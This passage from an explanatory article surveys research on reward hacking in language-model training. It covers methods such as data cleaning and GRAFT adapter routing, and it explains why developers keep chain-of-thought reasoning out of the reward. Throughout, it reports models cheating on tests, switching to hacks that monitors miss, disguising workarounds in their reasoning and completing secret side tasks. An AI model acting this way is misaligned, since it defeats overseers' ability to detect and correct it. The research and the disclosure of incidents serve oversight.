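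Khalifa and colleagues then removed all the hacks before fine-tuning and repeated the reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of problems honestly, more than with any other treatment they tried. Penalties during reinforcement learning also preserved honest performance, but instructions not to tamper with the tests sharply reduced it.

Removal probably worked so well because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already sometimes produces. Without the examples, this model rarely tried to hack, so training had little hacking to reinforce. Cleaning the fine-tuning data may not help models that discover hacks on their own, as two of the eight did.

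The result also depended on finding every hack. Another experiment gives some idea of what happens when a filter misses a few. The researchers fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. A lower share of hacks delayed hacking in all three models. It also reduced the final hacking rate in two of them, but the third reached about 80% whatever the share.

Outside such games, developers can rarely check the true answer exactly, but they need to do so only once, before training. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter model, warns of the same problem in choosing tasks for reinforcement learning. If developers keep tasks because the model sometimes passes them, they may select tasks that it can pass only by cheating. The report's audit of 4,352 episodes confirmed four hacks, all on the same task, so repairing or removing that task would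 have prevented them.

### Sending flagged episodes to a removable adapter

Screening discards flagged episodes. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues instead train part of the model on these episodes and later delete that part. Their method, GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), applies gradient routing to a pretrained model.

GRAFT freezes the original weights and adds two groups of neurons, the *retain adapter* and the *forget adapter*, to every layer. In the 8-billion-parameter model, together they increase the parameter count by about 0.7%. The monitor's flags determine which adapter learns from an episode.

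| Episode | Active adapters | Retain adapter | Forget adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | Both | Updates | Updates |
| Flagged | Both | Does not update | Updates with double weight |
| Anchor | Retain only | Updates | Does not update |

Anchor episodes come from a separate environment, ideally one where hacking is impossible. They train the model to work without the forget adapter, which the developer deletes at the end.

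The monitor never changes an episode's reward, so during training a flagged hack earns as much reward as a missed one, and the model gains nothing by switching to hacks that the monitor misses. Flagged episodes get double weight for the same reason. Each one updates only one of the two adapters, so at normal weight, training would push the model less towards flagged hacks than towards missed ones, and the monitor would act like part of the reward.

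Like screening, GRAFT leaves flagged episodes out of the group average, so the advantages of the five unflagged answers in the group of eight add up to zero. If the average covered all eight answers, the retain adapter would receive advantages of +0.375 twice and −0.625 three times, a total of −1.125. Ward and colleagues found that a negative total like this made the model less stable after they deleted the forget adapter.

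A missed hack still updates the retain adapter, with the same advantage as under screening. GRAFT can therefore do better than screening only if the forget adapter reduces the number of missed hacks or what the retain adapter learns from them.

### Results with an 8-billion-parameter model

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B in the Countdown-Code environment. They first fine-tuned the model on the data from that study, including the hacks, after which it hacked in 4.7% of episodes. Their monitor caught every hack of one kind and none of the others.

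Without intervention, the model learned to hack in most episodes. With a penalty, the detectable kind of hacking disappeared, but the model used another kind in about 26% of episodes. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no hacking, a clear case of concealment. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

With GRAFT, the model used the detectable hack in up to 38% of episodes while both adapters were active. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, the total hacking rate was 1.6%, lower than before training. In a version of the game where cheating was impossible, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the researchers deleted an adapter without having routed the flagged episodes to it, the hacking rate was still 22%, so the low rate depended on routing.

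But this experiment hardly tested whether GRAFT can remove hacks that the monitor misses, because such hacks never became common. The model was already earning full reward with detectable hacks, so training did little to encourage other kinds. This effect is useful in itself, and screening can't provide it because screening prevents the model from learning the detectable hack.

GRAFT's advantage also depended on the environment. When only half the prompts allowed hacking, inoculation prompting worked equally well.

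### Six toy environments

The other reinforcement learning tests used a model with 135 million parameters and six simple tasks, including addition, sorting and questions about cities. In one task, the model named the colour of an object and earned a small bonus for adding words like "actually". The monitor detected some of these words but not others. In each task, half the prompts allowed hacking.

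These tests also included screening, which Ward and colleagues call filtering. Both screening and penalties almost eliminated detectable hacks, but under both, the model learned to hack at high rates in ways the monitor missed. Avoiding a penalty therefore didn't prevent concealment. If the update drops every detectable hack, it can reinforce only the hacks that the monitor missed.

With GRAFT, the model never learned to avoid the monitor, even before the researchers deleted the forget adapter. After the deletion, it hacked less than with any other method and outperformed the original model on the tasks. In some environments, the model had used undetectable hacks throughout training, so the deletion must have suppressed forms of hacking that the monitor never flagged.

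The researchers also made the monitor randomly miss some of the detectable hacks. GRAFT led to less hacking than penalties at every miss rate they tried, and often still reduced hacking considerably when the monitor flagged only 10% of the detectable hacks. However, it often did worse on the task itself.

The comparison favours GRAFT in one respect, because the researchers chose environments where penalties fail. GRAFT also used some penalties. One-fifth of its episodes were anchor episodes, with a penalty for flagged hacks. These came from the same task because it was hard to find separate anchor environments for such a small model.

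### A supervised test with 32 billion parameters

Ward and colleagues also adapted GRAFT to supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3-32B on records of other models working on multi-step programming tasks. Half the records contained reward hacking. To simulate a monitor that misses most cases, they labelled only a random fifth of the hacks and sent those to the forget adapter. The other 90% of the records were unlabelled, and about 44% of them contained hacks.

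They compared the GRAFT model with one trained on filtered data, from which they had removed every hack. Both models attempted 99 new tasks with a prompt that explicitly asked them to cheat. The filtered-data model cheated on about 30% of tasks, the same as before training. The GRAFT model never cheated, and it solved about as many tasks honestly as the filtered-data model. The researchers read its attempts and found that it had always tried to solve the task as intended.

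Perfect filtering kept new hacks out of training, but the model still hacked on request as readily as before. GRAFT stopped the model from hacking on request as well. A model trained with two adapters but no routing hacked on about 80% of tasks, so the effect again required routing.

The researchers trained each model only once, and zero hacks in 99 tasks is compatible with a true rate of about 3%. When models were not asked to cheat, most methods produced hacks on fewer than 5% of tasks, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. Training with two adapters and no routing produced more correct solutions than GRAFT did. Refusing to cheat when asked may also be a drawback, because a user might want a model to look for flaws in a test. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their model was failing to follow instructions.

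### Why deletion removes missed hacks

Ward and colleagues suggest three explanations, one of which is that a model already using detectable hacks is under little pressure to find others. That explanation can't account for the results of the supervised test, where the examples were fixed in advance, or of the toy environments where undetectable hacks persisted.

The second is that the forget adapter works like an inoculation prompt, making a missed hack less surprising so that it changes the retain adapter less. The third is absorption, in which the forget adapter learns most of what a missed hack teaches. The evidence for both is limited. In the supervised test, GRAFT did better than a method that trained the forget adapter first and then froze it, which suggests that inoculation isn't the full explanation. But in exploratory tests, gradient sizes did not clearly differ between the two adapters,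 although they should if absorption is occurring.

Hacking spread from the arithmetic game to two other sets of programming problems. With both adapters active, the Qwen3-8B model hacked on 40% of problems in one set and 9% in the other, up from 12% and 1% before the training. Deleting the forget adapter also brought both of these rates back to about their original levels. Hacking did not spread in four of five further versions of these tests.

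### Costs and failures of GRAFT

GRAFT can remove useful skills along with the hacks. Honest successes update both adapters, so the developer ends up deleting some of what the model learned from them. Anchor episodes limit this loss. They made no significant difference in the Countdown-Code test, but in the toy environments, performance without them fell almost to zero in two cases and below the original model's in a third. A developer may struggle to find a suitable anchor environment that is free of hacks.

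Because GRAFT doesn't reduce the reward for hacking, the model may hack so consistently during training that it never practises the real task. This happened in a harder version of the sorting task, where the model couldn't tell which prompts allowed hacking and tried to hack on all of them. Penalties did slightly better there, because they made honest attempts worthwhile on more of the prompts.

Deletion also fails if the flagged hacks have too little in common with the missed ones. In the addition task, when the researchers reversed which hacks the monitor could detect, the GRAFT model still hacked about 60% of the time after deletion. The same swap made little difference in two other environments. A developer can't easily check for this in advance, because doing so would require examples of the hacks the monitor misses.

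The method can be combined with penalties. A developer with several monitors could use the ones that are hard to fool for penalties and the weaker ones for routing. In all the reinforcement learning tests of GRAFT, though, the monitors were simple rules with fixed blind spots, and each episode was a single answer. Nobody has yet reported how the method works with a language model as judge.

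## Keeping a model's reasoning out of the training signal

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A monitor that reads this text can detect a plan to cheat that the answer doesn't reveal. In tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors given only a model's actions and final answers. Developers leave reasoning out of the reward to keep it informative enough to monitor, whereas filtering, routing and screening are meant to stop a model from learning something.

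### Why developers avoid grading the reasoning

If the reward depends on how the reasoning looks, training favours reasoning that looks good. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model for thinking about misbehaviour can teach it to hide its intentions and keep misbehaving.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* compares a model's reasoning to a person's private thoughts, which nobody punishes. Under this policy, training favours reasoning that helps the model reach a high-scoring answer, whatever that reasoning looks like. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose subtitle calls such monitorability a "new and fragile" opportunity for AI safety.

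A developer can put pressure on a model's reasoning without penalising it. If the developer excludes episodes from training when a monitor flags their reasoning, training still reinforces hacks with innocent-looking reasoning.

### How the reward for an answer reaches the reasoning

Even a reward that depends only on the answer can change the reasoning. Drori and colleagues describe two ways this happens in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025). One is that the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to write harmless-looking answers can make its reasoning look harmless too.

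The other is the way reinforcement learning assigns credit. Let q be the prompt, c the reasoning, o the answer and π the probability that the model gives to a text. The advantage A(o) depends only on the answer. For each episode, the update follows

A(o) ∇ log π(c | q) + A(o) ∇ log π(o | c, q)

The first term changes how likely the reasoning is, and the second changes how likely the answer is given that reasoning. Both use the same advantage, so reasoning that comes before a high-scoring answer becomes more likely. The model also learns to reason better through the first term, so a developer can't simply delete it.

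Suppose a model sometimes hacks, and it writes candid reasoning in half of its episodes and bland reasoning in the other half. A monitor reads only the answers and gives a reward of 1 to those it passes and 0 to those it flags. It passes 60% of the answers that follow candid reasoning and 90% of those that follow bland reasoning, perhaps because a model that has described a hack in its reasoning tends to mention it in the answer. The average reward is 0.75, so the average advantage is −0.15 for candid reasoning and +0.15 for bland reasoning. Training therefore makes candid reasoning rarer, even though the monitor never reads it.

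### Separate models and targeted penalties

Drori and colleagues propose a remedy for each problem. They deal with shared weights by using one model to write the reasoning and another to write the answer. Training the second model to write acceptable answers does not change the first model's weights.

To deal with credit assignment, they apply the penalty for a bad answer only to the answer's own tokens. If the developer computes separate advantages for the task score and the penalty, the update becomes

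A_task ∇ log π(c | q) + (A_task + A_penalty) ∇ log π(o | c, q)

If an answer solves the task but breaks a rule, with a task advantage of +0.5 and a penalty advantage of −0.8, its reasoning tokens receive +0.5 and its answer tokens receive −0.3, the sum of the two. In the example with candid and bland reasoning, the whole reward came from the monitor, so the reasoning tokens would receive nothing and this term would not favor bland reasoning over candid reasoning.

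Neither remedy is complete on its own. If the developer trains both models on the full reward, the reasoning model is still rewarded or penalized for the answer. With a single model, a targeted penalty still changes weights that also produce the reasoning. Targeting may also make the penalty less effective, because the update keeps reinforcing reasoning that led to a high task score, even if that reasoning also led the model to break a rule.

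Targeting also requires a penalty that the developer can separate from the task score, so it cannot be used when the task score itself rewards the wrong behaviour.

### When the task reward is wrong

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested this case with three open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. For each of three tasks, they trained one copy of each model with a correct reward and another with a flawed one. Both rewards depended only on the answer. A monitor model then read the task and the reasoning, but not the answer, and judged whether the trained model was pursuing the stated task or something else.

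The score in the table is the share of episodes the monitor flagged from the model with the flawed reward, multiplied by the share it left unflagged from the model with the correct reward. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flags nothing scores 0. The figures are averages over the three models. The last column shows the effect of a remedy Yan and Hewitt developed.

| Task | What the flawed reward favoured | Hacking, correct reward | Hacking, flawed reward | Monitor's score | Score with remedy |
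|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 0% | 100% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Compare two equally good answers | The answer from Google's Gemini | 0% | 98% | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Solve a coding problem | Passing some tests and failing others | 14% | 62% | 0.17 | 0.82 |

The monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. In the writing task, models reasoned mainly about how to stay within the length limit, then wrote answers up to three times that long. Credit assignment can explain why this mismatch survives training. The overlong answer earned the reward, so the update also reinforced the reasoning about keeping it short. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases like "Output code".

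Replacing the GPT-4.1 mini monitor with a newer and better one, GPT-5.6 Luna, raised the score by only 0.12 on average. The score did not improve on the comparison task, where a preference for Gemini rarely appeared in the reasoning.

The conflict between the prompt and the reward was not the only cause. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the average score on the writing task fell further, from 0.32 to 0.23. The largest model's score rose, because its reasoning listed so many topics that the monitor could guess the answer would be long.

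The word "degrades" in the title is a little strong, since the scores mostly stayed low as hacking spread, rather than falling from a high starting point. The hacks were also easy. A model can write too much or favour one company's answers without planning it in writing, so these results provide little evidence about misbehaviour that takes many steps of reasoning.

### Training a model to state what earns the reward

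Yan and Hewitt's remedy aims to make the reasoning reveal the hack without the developer having to know in advance what it is. They train a model on the flawed reward and store its answers and scores at regular intervals. Another language model compares high-scoring and low-scoring answers and writes eight guesses about what the reward favours. The researchers keep the guess that most improves an untrained model's reward when they add it to the prompt.

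The researchers then restart training from the original model. Half of each prompt's episodes include the chosen description, and the gradient update leaves it out, as in the recontextualisation experiment by Azarbal and colleagues. This teaches the model to mention the reward in its reasoning without being told about it. One coding model wrote, "We need to produce buggy solution".

The monitor flagged 85% of hacks, up from 18%. The models still hacked 79% of the time, down from 87%, so the method mostly exposes hacking without preventing it. It also requires a second training run and causes some false alarms. In the comparison task, models trained on the correct reward learned to write that they should score the two answers equally regardless of quality, which the monitor often wrongly flagged as a hack.

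### Accidental exposure at Anthropic

Leaving reasoning out of the reward is a simple policy, but a developer has to apply it in every training environment. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, reports that a technical error let reward code read the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some episodes, the reward code included preference models, which are trained to predict which answers people would prefer. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

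Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed the model's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to keep secrets. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In episodes with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% in earlier models to about 3.8% in Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, so the increase can't be attributed to the error. Isolating the error's effect would require comparing Mythos Preview with a model trained in the same way without the error.

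In a more reassuring test, replacing the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase did not make the model worse at solving them, so it was not relying on information hidden in the exact wording. The reasoning could still leave out something important.

Anthropic also describes two less direct ways in which pressure could have reached the reasoning. First, filters that could read the reasoning had selected some of the fine-tuning data. Second, early in training, the model learned from transcripts of older Claude models, which had learned from still older ones. The earliest models had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning, and a later model might inherit that habit even if no reward was ever based on its own reasoning.

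*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, criticises Anthropic for exposing its models' reasoning to the training signal more than once. An earlier error exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this. The critique acknowledges that Anthropic's risk assessment did not rely much on reading the reasoning.

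Redwood Research argues that checking 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that all 100 samples miss them is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. The same check would have had about a 99% chance of missing the smaller error. An automated test that changes only the reasoning in a recorded episode and recomputes the reward would work better for that error. If the reward changes by more than its normal random variation, the reward depends on the reasoning. Redwood estimates that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

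Training on a model's answers may be a bigger problem than these accidents. A Redwood researcher guesses that Claude models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do, largely because they don't distinguish strongly between the reasoning and the answer, and sometimes reason in the answer itself. If so, training on the answers would also shape the reasoning, an effect of shared weights that Drori and colleagues describe.

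### OpenAI's lapse and the decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has also accidentally graded models' reasoning during training. After investigating the affected models, it reported in May 2026 that the training was unlikely to have substantially affected how well monitors could read their reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* largely accepts this conclusion, saying that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

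Four months later, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of a new model, GPT-6 Astra, was markedly harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because it was shorter and often left out evidence that a monitor needs. In coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly called it a way around the rules. The gap in monitorability mostly closed when Astra wrote longer reasoning, though not in every test.

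Astra could also control its reasoning much better than Sol. OpenAI gave the models instructions about how to reason, such as avoiding certain words or alternating between capital and lowercase letters. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. When told to think about anything except a history question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered the question correctly. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal reasoning that a task required, which suggests the risk is greatest for misbehaviour that needs little thought.

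None of this shows that a reward penalised Astra's reasoning. A more capable model may need to write less. Press reports also suggested that a new architecture let Astra do more of its reasoning internally, though OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls preserving readable reasoning a core goal of its research, but adds that the results make other ways of checking a model's alignment more important.

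Outsiders can rarely find out what caused such a decline. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) examines what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish about their models' reasoning. It recommends five disclosures, including access to the unedited reasoning for qualified outsiders and a measure of how much that reasoning improves monitoring. It does not prioritise disclosing how much training pressure the reasoning was under, because outsiders often can't verify it and developers regard their training methods as commercially sensitive. Access to the reasoning would let an auditor measure how informative it is, but finding an error like Anthropic's would also require access to the reward code.
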